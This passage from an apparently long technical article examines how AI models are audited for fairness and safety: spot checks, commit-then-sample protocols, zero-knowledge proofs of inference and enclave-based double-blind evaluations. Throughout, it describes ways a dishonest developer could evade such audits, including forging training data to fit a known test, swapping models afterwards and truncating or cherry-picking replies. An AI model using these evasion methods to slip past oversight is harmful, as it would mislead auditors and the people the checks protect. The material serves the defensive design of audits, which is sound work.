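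With 2,000 candidates and an audit set of 400, both evenly split between the groups, a developer that wants a 95 per cent chance of passing would use a safety margin of √(2 ln 80 / 200), or about 0.21. To hide an excess of 0.01, it would change 220 answers, compared with two in an ordinary audit.

The protection is weaker than this comparison suggests, because the theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass reliably, and a developer can make fewer and risk failing. Suppose the tolerance is five points and the true gap is six. The safety margin of 21 points is larger than the tolerance, so the developer can't reach the theorem's guarantee. The most it can do is remove the gap, which takes 60 changes, or 3 per cent of the table. With 20 unrecognised check queries, the auditor would catch this 46 per cent of the time. But the developer could also change just ten answers, which brings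 the gap down to exactly five points, and pass about half the time. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so the auditor's chance of catching it is still about 9.5 per cent. The chance of detection depends on the share of false answers, and a larger candidate set increases only their number. Detection improves when the developer wants a safety margin, because it then has to falsify a larger share.

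The same interpretation applies to the experiments. Godinot and colleagues tested R2esPIR on three datasets and seven pairs of groups. The developer wanted to hide half of its true gap, and the audit set was half the size of the candidate set. The table shows three of the seven pairs, with 50 check queries.

| Data and groups compared | True gap | Answers changed: ordinary audit | Answers changed: R2esPIR | Detection: ordinary audit | Detection: R2esPIR |
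|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 2.8 points | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Predictions of reoffending, by race | 16.4 points | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 0.8 points | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

With few check queries, R2esPIR roughly doubled the chance of detection. However, the safety margin was larger than the tolerance in all seven cases, so these figures are for a developer that removes the gap entirely. A developer that hid only half of it, as in the ordinary audit, would have changed the same share of answers under both protocols. Neither audit can do much when the gap is tiny and one group makes up only 8 per cent of the data, as in the hate-speech case.

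The retrieval itself takes little time or traffic. A table of 128 kibibytes can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and reading one of them took about a millisecond and eight kibibytes of traffic. Reading one answer from a table of eight gibibytes took 3.6 seconds. These figures exclude the preparation, in which the developer has to run its model on every candidate.

Godinot and colleagues suggest drawing a separate sample from each group so that neither sample is too small. They also consider having the developer label the smaller group first, which would force it to make its last corrections in the larger group, where each change has less effect. They warn that this order could itself give the developer useful information.

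R2esPIR holds the developer to a table of answers, but doesn't show that the developer's model produced them. To show that, the developer needs to prove each computation or run it on hardware the auditor trusts. The developer also sees every candidate question, so it can train a model to behave well on all of them.

### Why clever questions don't help against flexible models

An auditor might learn more from a limited number of questions by choosing each one based on the earlier answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines when this works. In the paper's scenario, the developer answers truthfully during the audit and switches to another model afterwards. The auditor can repeat its old questions at any time, so the new model has to give the same answers to those, but its answers to other questions can differ. The auditor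 knows what type of model the developer uses, such as decision trees, but not the specific model.

They measure the auditor's remaining uncertainty by taking all the models of that type that agree with the answers so far and finding the largest difference between any two of their parity gaps. A gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the difference can be at most 2. If the type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the difference is

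2 − (s_1 + s_0)

where s_1 and s_0 are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has asked about. After questions about a tenth of each group, the difference is still 1.8, and the developer could switch to a model with almost any gap. The formula contains only the number of people asked about in each group, so it makes no difference which people the auditor picks. No strategy does better than random sampling with the right numbers from each group.

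Few real models can produce every possible pattern, but many can fit any labels on a training set of reasonable size and still predict well on other data. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that choosing questions cleverly doesn't help the auditor against these models either. They also tested 500 combinations of model type and settings, from linear models to large collections of decision trees, on three tabular datasets, using a tenth of the records as the audit set. The more flexible the model, the further its gap could move after the audit. The change came close to the maximum of 2 on two of the datasets, but the effect was weaker on the third, which concerns reoffending. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left the developer little room to change the gap.

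Godinot and colleagues hoped their 2024 results would persuade regulators to ask for more than black-box access. In practice, an auditor loses nothing by sampling at random, and random sampling is easy to explain to a developer that suspects the test was rigged. The auditor should focus on preventing the developer from switching models, for example by having it commit to its weights.

### Models fitted to a known test

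A commitment doesn't help if the developer has already seen the test. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that saves money by refusing claims and has to show that its model judges them accurately. The insurer learns the audit set in advance and chooses its training data so that an honestly trained model gets those cases right and refuses nearly everyone else. It then commits to the model and gives a zero-knowledge proof of its accuracy on the audit set. The proof is valid, and the insurer uses the same model for its customers. But the auditor has learned almost nothing about how the insurer will treat those customers, because the proof covers only the audit set.

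Luck and colleagues tested such data forging on six public datasets common in fairness research, mostly with audit sets of 1,000 cases. In one test, a model had over 99 per cent accuracy in the audit but under 30 per cent on fresh cases from the same source, which is worse than chance for a yes-or-no decision. On three of the datasets, they also made unfair models look fair. The parity gap was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 outside it, where the model approved nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. In some experiments, the developer needed to know only a small fraction of the audit set in advance.

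A second proof, that the developer trained the model correctly on the data it committed to, would not have caught any of this, because the developer did train it correctly. Luck and colleagues also compared the training data with the audit set, using Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares how widely values are spread. Both tests regularly missed the cheating because they found no difference. They also proved that for decision trees a developer can always get past Welch's test. They think other statistical tests are unlikely to do better, but leave the question open. Their evidence is firmest for decision trees, since they report only preliminary experiments for neural networks and another tree-based method.

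They then examined nine published schemes for auditing models under cryptographic proof and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as designed, including one that certifies privacy-protecting training, where the weakness lies in the training data. The other three are vulnerable if the audit uses a public dataset, as their designers suggest it can. Luck and colleagues stress that they have not broken the cryptography, which is sound. The schemes are vulnerable because their designers either left open when the developer sees the test or assumed that the developer was honest about its data.

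The three resistant schemes use different methods to keep the developer from preparing for the test. In one, the developer commits to its model before the client reveals the test. Both put down deposits, and the developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy. Another gives each customer a certificate about that customer's own case, so there is no audit set to prepare for. The third can fall back on questions that customers ask once the model is in use. All three schemes prove results only for the cases they check and don't calculate what those results imply for other people.

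### Commit, then sample, then prove

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is mostly a matter of order:

1. The developer sends the auditor a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws n cases at random from the population it cares about and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the required standard on those cases.

The auditor draws the sample after the model is fixed, and the developer could not have known which cases would come up. For this model, the test cases are therefore no different from future customers drawn from the same population. This holds whether the developer trained the model honestly, used forged data or set the weights by hand.

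Luck and colleagues prove a general theorem about this protocol, assuming that the commitment is binding and the proof system is sound. If an honest developer's model meets the standard in the whole population, it fails the audit with at most the probability that such a model would fail the statistical test on a random sample. If a dishonest developer's model misses even a slightly relaxed standard, it passes with at most the probability that such a model would pass the test, plus the tiny chance of faking the proof. The auditor can therefore choose its sample size with ordinary statistics, as if the developer were honest.

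### How many cases the auditor needs

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model's true error rate, its share of wrong answers in the whole population, is at most t. The error rate in a sample will be a little higher or lower by chance, so the auditor allows a margin δ and passes any model with a measured error rate of at most t + δ. With n test cases, the probability that a good model fails is at most

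2e^(−2nδ²)

The same limit applies to the probability of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ. With 10,000 cases and a margin δ of 0.02, nδ² is 4 and both probabilities are at most 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. If the auditor wants an error rate of no more than 5 per cent, it passes models that get up to 7 per cent of the sample wrong. If a model passes, the auditor can conclude that its true error rate is at most 9 per cent, because a worse model would have had less than one chance in a thousand of passing. Models with true error rates between 5 and 9 per cent may pass or fail.

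Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. For the same confidence, a margin of 0.01 takes 40,000 cases and a margin of 0.001 takes four million. With only 400 cases, the margin is 0.1, so a pass would limit the true error rate to t + 0.2. The work the developer must do to produce the proof usually grows with the number of cases too.

Measuring a parity gap needs larger samples, because it compares two rates that each vary by chance. The bound behind R2esPIR's safety margin implies that measuring a gap to within two percentage points, with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a larger error, takes about 41,500 people in the smaller group. If that group is a tenth of the population, a simple random sample would need about 415,000 people, while an auditor that draws equal numbers from both groups would need 83,000. The bound is conservative and a sharper calculation would give lower numbers,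 but 400 people are certainly too few. With 200 in each group and approval rates near one half, chance typically moves the measured gap by about five points. A model with a six-point gap would then pass a test with a five-point tolerance about 40 per cent of the time, even if the developer did not cheat.

These probabilities are for a single attempt. A developer that submits 100 bad models, each tested on a fresh sample of 10,000, has up to a 7 per cent chance that at least one passes. An auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish how many there were.

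### Why an audit set wears out

The developer receives the whole audit set in the second step of the protocol, so the auditor can't reuse those cases for any model the developer commits to later. Mixing a few new cases into an old set doesn't solve this, because knowing part of the set was enough to forge data in some of the experiments. The auditor also has to assume that one developer may pass the cases to another.

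The auditor can still use one set for many models if their developers all commit before any of them sees it. For example, a regulator could have every lender commit to its model in the morning, then send them all the same 10,000 cases in the afternoon. The chance that at least one bad model passes grows with the number of models, so the regulator would need a somewhat larger sample.

Otherwise, Luck and colleagues see three options. The auditor can collect fresh cases for every audit, which is slow and expensive if experts have to label them. It can keep the cases hidden during the audit through secure multi-party computation, which takes much more computation. Or it can audit continuously on real users' questions, which requires their cooperation. Luck and colleagues leave a detailed comparison to later work.

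### Who chooses the population

The theorem covers the population the auditor samples from, so somebody has to choose that population. For a lending model, it should be the people who will apply for loans. An auditor that samples from national census records may test the model on people who would never borrow from this lender. Nobody has a list of all the requests a general chatbot will receive, and a guarantee about one collection of requests doesn't apply to another.

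The developer usually knows its customers best, but it can cheat if it supplies the test data. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the developer generates artificial records from part of its training data and sends them to the auditor with the model's answers. The auditor then doesn't need to know the population or reveal any data of its own. But Luck and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer can change the answers it sends. Even if it had to prove that the answers came from its model, it would still know the test in advance and could forge training data to match.

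If the auditor chooses the test cases alone, an honest developer may worry that they were picked to make it fail. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) generates the test data in a way that neither side can manipulate. It combines commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and coin tossing, a standard technique by which two parties who distrust each other produce a random number together. In the simplest version, each party secretly picks a number from 0 to 9,999 and sends the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers, add them, and keep the last four digits. The commitments prevent either party from changing its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random if at least one of them chose at random. The parties can use the result to decide which test cases to generate. A party that dislikes the outcome could refuse to reveal its number, so the rules have to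 count a refusal by the developer as a failed audit.

Masserova and colleagues tested AudiFair on decision trees, neural networks and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small trees. For an XGBoost model of 100 trees and 10,000 test cases with ten features each, the developer needed 42 seconds to produce the proof and the auditor needed two seconds to check it. The whole audit takes place before the developer releases the model and uses no data from real users.

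Coin tossing ensures that nobody picks the individual cases, but the two sides still have to agree on what realistic cases look like. If the generator produces applicants unlike the real ones, a fair draw from it proves little about real applicants. Generated cases also suit parity tests better than accuracy tests. A parity test needs only the model's decisions, while an accuracy test requires knowing whether each applicant would have repaid, and an invented applicant has no repayment history.

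Another way to get the right population is to use data from the model's actual customers. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* objects to certifying a model on a fixed dataset, because its users may change over time and the developer may cheat. It proposes certificates based on the data the developer receives while the model is in use. The auditor then doesn't have to guess who the customers will be, but the most informative evidence arrives only after the model has started making decisions about them. The scheme also assumes that the developer, its customers and the auditor don't collude, so its guarantee doesn't cover a developer that invents customers or pays real ones to help.

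## Running the audit under cryptographic proof

Fresh test cases are useful only if the committed model is the one answering them. A zero-knowledge proof can establish this, but producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Until recently, this made such proofs impractical for large language models.

### Turning a neural network into equations

Neural networks compute with decimals, but proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer's software multiplies every number by a scale factor and rounds the result. With a scale factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.5372 becomes 537. A larger factor reduces rounding error, but the proof then requires more computation.

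The software then puts every number the model computes for an input into a large grid and writes constraints the numbers must satisfy. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses constraints that can require two cells to be equal, a formula made of additions and multiplications to hold within a row, or some cells in a row to match an entry in a fixed table. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products, which such formulas express directly. Division is harder to express because the proof system can only add and multiply.

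Suppose the model has to divide a by c and round down. The developer works out the answer b and the remainder r, and the proof checks that

a = b × c + r, with 0 ≤ r < c

For 17 divided by 5, b is 3 and r is 2. Without the condition on r, the developer could claim that b is 2 and r is 7. To enforce the condition, the developer proves that r and c − r − 1 both appear in a table of whole numbers starting at 0.

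The answer b needs a limit too, because proof systems do arithmetic modulo a large prime. If the prime were 101, then 64 × 5 = 320 would be the same as 17, and the developer could claim that 17 divided by 5 is 64. Real systems use much larger primes, but large models also produce much larger numbers. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and a single step of the models he tested can produce a total of about half a billion. He therefore attaches limits to every constraint so that no total can pass the prime and start again from zero.

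Rounding to the nearest whole number takes a slightly different equation:

2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 18 divided by 5, the left side is 41, which is 10 × 4 + 1, so b is 4. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested image classifiers, rounding down instead lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Exponentials and other non-linear steps cannot be written exactly as additions and multiplications. Instead, the software computes a table of inputs and outputs in advance, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*).

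Rounding can still ruin these steps. For example, language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. If the exponentials are 0.5 and 1, the probabilities are one third and two thirds. With a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, and their sum becomes 1,500. Dividing gives 0.33 and 0.67, which round to 0 and 1, so a probability of two thirds becomes a certainty. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the exponentials by the scale factor again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667.

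The finished grid can hold billions of numbers, far too many to send, so the developer encodes them as polynomials and sends commitments to those. If all the constraints hold, certain combinations of the polynomials are equal, and the auditor checks this by comparing their values at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points, so if the point is drawn from 2^124 possibilities, a false claim passes the check with a probability of about one in 2^104. In practice, the developer usually gets the random point by hashing its own commitments, so it can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later. The developer also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that their values don't reveal the weights.

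### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system, ZkAudit, that covers training as well as testing. It works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training will use the examples, so the developer can't influence the model by arranging them.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model. For each batch of examples, it proves that the weights changed as the training rule requires.
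4. The developer publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
5. The auditor sends a function of the data and weights. The developer computes it, and proves that it used the committed data and weights.

The function can be anything the two sides agree on. For example, a copyright holder could ask whether any training image closely resembles one of its own, and the developer would prove the answer without showing the images.

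Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the scale factor, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At the highest precision, the trained classifiers were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than those trained with ordinary arithmetic. The models were small by today's standards, such as one that sorted skin photographs into 23 diseases.

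Testing whether a film recommender pushed a particular film down its rankings cost $10.59 for an estimate accurate to within one percentage point, and 42 cents for one accurate to within five. A copyright check on 1,020 pictures of flowers cost $108. The proofs of training cost extra, starting at $282 for an image classifier that came within 1 per cent of ordinary accuracy. The most expensive example was an $8,456 audit that trained the recommender twice to see how changing its inputs or settings affected its recommendations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit, although that covers a whole company and theirs covered one small model.

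ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) but not its weights. It also doesn't protect against poisoned data, whether an outsider or the developer chose the bad examples. More recent work, such as *zkLLMPoT* (2026), has extended training proofs to language models of up to 13 billion parameters.

If the auditor cares only how the finished model behaves, the developer can skip the training proofs. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the developer proves the model's output on each item of a test dataset and combines the proofs into a certificate of the model's score. Customers can check the certificate without repeating the test.

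### Proofs for large language models

The first proofs for language models with billions of parameters were very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a 7-billion-parameter model with *ZKTorch* (2025), a general tool for turning models into proofs. Another system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds for the commitment and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

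Two systems published in November 2026 are far faster. The AI developer Anthropic and its collaborators tested theirs, FlashProve, on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on a single H100, a common data-centre chip, with 24 processor cores. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Preparing the commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment can be used for about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of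 the same model.

FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. It can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

The other system is Solberg's Sable. It proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for 6.4 cents. It proves 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Sable's proofs are much larger, at about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens. They also aren't zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the computation. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct secret weights, so he recommends Sable in its current form for models whose weights are already public.

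### What a 10,000-prompt audit would cost

Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 prompts and wants a proof for every answer. If each prompt and its answer fill FlashProve's 1,024-token window, the developer must process 10.24 million tokens. This takes about 26 hours on one H100 and costs roughly $80 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Help Net Security reports that proving takes about 72 times the chip time ordinary software needs for the same work, so answering without proofs would take about 22 minutes. The proofs total 188 gigabytes. Checking them one after another would take the auditor 47 hours, but a single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so 24 threads working on different proofs could finish in under two and a half hours, given enough memory.

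| System and model | Length of each test | Proving time for 10,000 tests on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| *ZKTorch*, 7 billion parameters | One generated token | 306 days |
| zkLLM, 13 billion parameters | One pass | 93 days, plus the commitment |
| Sable, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 11 days |
| FlashProve, 400 billion parameters (17 billion active) | 1,024 tokens | 26 hours |

These estimates multiply each published speed by 10,000. The machines differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. With Sable, the whole audit would cost about $640. It would also use more than half of the 19,000 proofs a developer could give before revealing its secret weights, so a second audit of the same size would reveal them.

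At these prices, cost no longer rules out proving short answers from a large open model. Frontier models are harder because their developers rarely publish their size, and because the models reason at length and use tools, so a single test can easily run to 100,000 tokens. FlashProve can't handle anything close to that. Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones, requires work that grows with the square of the length. In Sable, it already accounts for about half of the work at 16,384 tokens. By extrapolation from that share, a proof for 100,000 tokens would take Sable about 2.4 hours, and 10,000 such proofs would take 100 graphics cards ten days. This estimate ignores memory, and the 16,384-token proof already fills three quarters of the card's memory.

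### The whole-number copy of the model

A proof covers the whole-number version of the model, but customers usually get a version that computes with decimals, which can give different answers. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Given the same Wikipedia text, they agreed on the most likely next token 86.3 per cent of the time. The whole-number version scored 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 83.2 for the decimal version, and 88.0 against 88.6 on a set of school mathematics problems.

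Small differences add up over a long answer, because one changed token alters everything that follows. Solberg cites a disagreement rate of 6.8 per cent for FlashProve's version of its model on one set of texts. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that FlashProve's researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary software and found none that matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A failed match is therefore not evidence that a developer swapped its model.

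Some of the loss may be avoidable. *ZKTorch* reports accuracy matching that of the standard versions on a suite of mostly smaller models. Solberg traced about a third of Sable's loss to the low precision of two quantities used in attention. He estimates that raising their precision would make proofs 30 to 68 per cent slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which tested a different proof system on the small language model GPT-2, found that weight precision affected proving time much less than text length did.

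There are two ways to deal with the remaining gap. The auditor can measure how far the two versions differ and widen its tolerance accordingly, which works for a score averaged over thousands of questions but less well for a single dangerous answer. Or the developer can give customers the whole-number version. Solberg wrote software to run that version for customers. It generated text about as fast as a common 8-bit version of the same model when serving one user, and at 79 per cent of that version's speed when serving 32. It read long prompts 2.7 times slower with 32 users.

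### Proving a random sample

The auditor can cut the cost by asking for proofs of only some of the work, and choosing which after the developer has committed to all of it. As with check queries, if a share σ of the pieces is wrong and the auditor picks k at random, it catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

If a developer falsified half of the pieces, ten proofs give the auditor a 99.9 per cent chance of catching it. If it falsified only 1 per cent, the auditor needs 688 proofs for the same chance.

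Suppose the developer commits to 10,000 answers and the auditor asks for proofs of 300. If all 300 are correct, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the answers are false, so false answers could have changed the measured error rate by at most one percentage point. The usual statistical margin for 10,000 cases, at the same confidence, adds another 1.4 points. Using only the 300 proven answers would have given a margin of about eight points. The 9,700 unproven answers therefore make the result much more precise, with almost no extra work for the developer.

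The method is of little use when the developer can pass the audit by falsifying only a few answers. In the earlier lending example, with two false answers among 400, requiring proofs for 100 of the answers would expose the developer 44 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would take as many proofs as the number of check queries needed for the same chance, although the auditor wouldn't have to know the right answers in advance.

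*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies sampling within a single answer. The developer runs the model on ordinary software and commits to its intermediate results, and a background program proves a random selection of the steps. Each step may differ from the exact result by a small rounding error, so the developer doesn't need a whole-number copy of the model.

Because the developer obtains the random selection by hashing, it can secretly retry if it dislikes the result. Song allows for 2^64 attempts. To detect answers in which at least half of the computation is wrong, the system then needs 105 samples from each of three pools, which keeps the risk of missing one at about one in two trillion (2^64 × 0.5^105). If the threshold is a tenth instead of a half, the total rises from 315 samples to 2,073 and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. When an outside party supplies the randomness,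 Song uses 153 samples for a one-in-a-million risk. Proving these took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the approach's advantage on a large model remains undemonstrated.

Below the threshold, the system always accepts wrong computation. Song set the default at one half to catch a company that saves money by answering customers with a cheaper model, which makes most of the computation wrong. He explicitly excludes a provider that does all the work and then alters a few words. But a developer trying to pass an audit would do exactly that, because it is willing to pay for the computation as long as the answer looks good. An auditor should therefore sample whole answers or require a full proof of the steps that choose the words.

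*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) makes the proof even smaller. The developer commits to all the values inside the network, then reveals those along a single path. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, the developer must also reveal the weights along the path, so an auditor that repeats the check many times gradually learns the model.

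### Computing the audit jointly

The developer has to see an audit question to prove the model's answer to it, so the question is no longer reliable for later audits. Secure multi-party computation hides the question from the developer and the weights from the auditor.

The earlier example showed how two parties can add numbers that they hold only as random-looking shares. Multiplication requires some preparation. Suppose they want to multiply x = 7 and y = 5. They start with shares of two random numbers, a = 3 and b = 4, and of the product ab = 12. They then reveal x − a = 4 and y − b = 1, which tells them nothing about x and y because neither party knows a or b. Each can now compute its share of

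xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35

Every multiplication of secret numbers requires another exchange of this kind. The parties can handle a whole matrix at once, which reduces the traffic, but non-linear steps take many more exchanges. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of the overhead to communication.

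The basic method also assumes that both parties follow the protocol, which an auditor can't expect of a dishonest developer. Versions that withstand cheating require sending far more data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues roughly estimated that training an image classifier of just eight layers this way would take up to five petabytes (five million gigabytes) of data transfer and $450,000 in cloud data charges.

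Running a finished model takes much less computation than training one. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe Priveri, a system that runs a language model under multi-party computation and adds check queries at random positions to catch deviations. It takes about 22 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 10,000 one-word answers would take two and a half days, and 10,000 replies of 100 tokens would take about eight months. The system also assumes that the parties running the computation don't collude, which would be a strong assumption if the developer hired all of them.

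The developer might also enter the wrong weights. This is a particular problem when several organisations, such as hospitals that can't share patient records, have trained a model together under multi-party computation, because none of them may ever have seen the whole model or the combined data. Lycklama and colleagues designed Arc to audit such models. As Scaramuzza and colleagues describe it, Arc issues concise receipts based on commitments, so that a later audit can check that it is using the same data and model. This avoids the overhead of a full zero-knowledge proof and is up to 10,000 times faster than methods based on hashing.

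Scaramuzza and colleagues compared full proofs with sampling, multi-party computation and trusted hardware. They conclude that full proofs suit on-demand audits, where someone checks a limited number of answers and needs both secrecy and certainty. This conclusion doesn't extend to proving every answer a busy service gives.

### What correct execution leaves open

A valid proof guarantees only the statement that the equations express, and the programmers may have written the wrong equations. If they forget one limit on a number, the developer could prove a false answer without breaking any cryptography. Solberg tested this on small models. His checking program rejected a forged proof, but accepted the same proof once he had removed one limit. Another forgery, which changed every word the model generated, would have passed if he had written one constraint slightly differently. Anthropic's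 collaborators proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. But according to Help Net Security, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running program match. An auditor can at least check the developer's proofs with two independently written programs.

The statement may also cover less than the auditor assumes. FlashProve's main test proved only one token per request, although Ticong reports that checking every token of a reply did not measurably change the speed. According to Solberg, FlashProve would accept a reply that the developer had cut short as if it were complete. If the auditor is testing whether a model gives dangerous instructions, the developer could stop each reply before the instructions begin. The proof therefore has to cover the rule for when a reply ends, as Sable's does.

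Many models also generate text partly at random. A developer that controls the random numbers can generate several replies, keep the most harmless one and prove that the model produced it. FlashProve avoids this by always taking the most likely word, so it reveals little about the less likely replies that customers sometimes receive. Sable instead derives the random numbers from a value that the client supplies. In an audit, the client would be the auditor.

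Finally, a developer can claim that its software failed to produce a proof for an awkward question. Even an honest developer can't produce a proof for some extreme inputs, because Sable's whole-number model is undefined for them. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to provoke one, so genuine failures should be very rare. The auditor and developer can agree beforehand to count every missing proof as a wrong answer.

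## Running the audit inside trusted hardware

An enclave can show with less computation that the committed model produced the answers, and it can also keep the auditor's questions secret. But the auditor has to trust the chips and everyone with physical access to them.

In August 2026, Google let two outside bodies test one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the testers couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the test prompts. One tester, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts concerned dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The other tester, Singapore's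 AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute had tried the method in 2024, but only with a public model and public data.

### One audit from launch to shutdown

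Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure behind the pilot:

1. The two sides agree on the audit, and one of them launches the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. As the enclave starts, the processor creates a new key to encrypt its memory. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the audit program, hashes the next layer before handing control to it. The enclave also creates a secret key and a matching public key.
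3. The developer and the auditor each request an attestation. It contains the hashes, the public key and a random number chosen by whoever made the request, which shows that nobody is replaying an old attestation. Each side checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
4. If everything matches, both sides send their files over connections that only this enclave can decrypt. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor sends the tests and the code that scores them.
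5. Each side reads the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the approved code, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

A matching hash shows only that the enclave loaded a particular file. To learn what that file does, someone has to build it from public source code and get identical bits. The auditor can do this itself or rely on others, since one honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitute. Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the processor's firmware, so both sides have to trust it.

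The software that starts the enclave can't be secret. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the processor needs this code unencrypted to begin running it. The enclave can then fetch more code in encrypted form, including the developer's secret code.

That secret code could copy the auditor's tests and send them out, and the auditor can't read the code to rule this out. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that even a very valuable program consists of elementary operations that aren't secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. The developer may black out parts of its code as long as those parts use only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. Software in the enclave checks this and attests to it. The auditor can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way.

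### Who checks which signature

A large model needs graphics chips as well as a processor, and each has its own attestation. The graphics chip is untrusted by default, so the enclave obtains a signed report from it. The chip releases the keys for the encrypted link between them only after the whole chain of attestations has been verified.

| Signed item | Signer | Who checks it | What it establishes |
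|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the processor's key | Intel or AMD | Developer and auditor, or a service acting for them | The processor is genuine |
| Report on the enclave | The processor | Developer and auditor, or a service acting for them | Which software started, and which public key belongs to it |
| Report on the graphics chip | The chip, with a key that Nvidia certifies | The enclave, and anyone who later examines the evidence | The chip is genuine and has its protections switched on |
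| Summary of the checks (in the Google pilot) | Google's attestation service | Developer and auditor | Google's service accepted the reports |

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Google, the company under audit, also ran the data centre, and its own service verified and signed the enclave's attestation. The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders can't rebuild it exactly because the build uses private signing keys. Google's model also relied on proprietary operations that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to an approved list.

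The pilot's main purpose was to prevent AVERI's prompts from leaking accidentally into Google's training data, and the arrangement protected well against that. But if Google had wanted to cheat, it would have controlled much of the evidence AVERI relied on. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now hold such audits back more than hardware speed does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

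### Attestable Audits

The Google pilot kept two sets of secrets. An audit also needs a result that outsiders can check, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype to provide one. They set six security goals:

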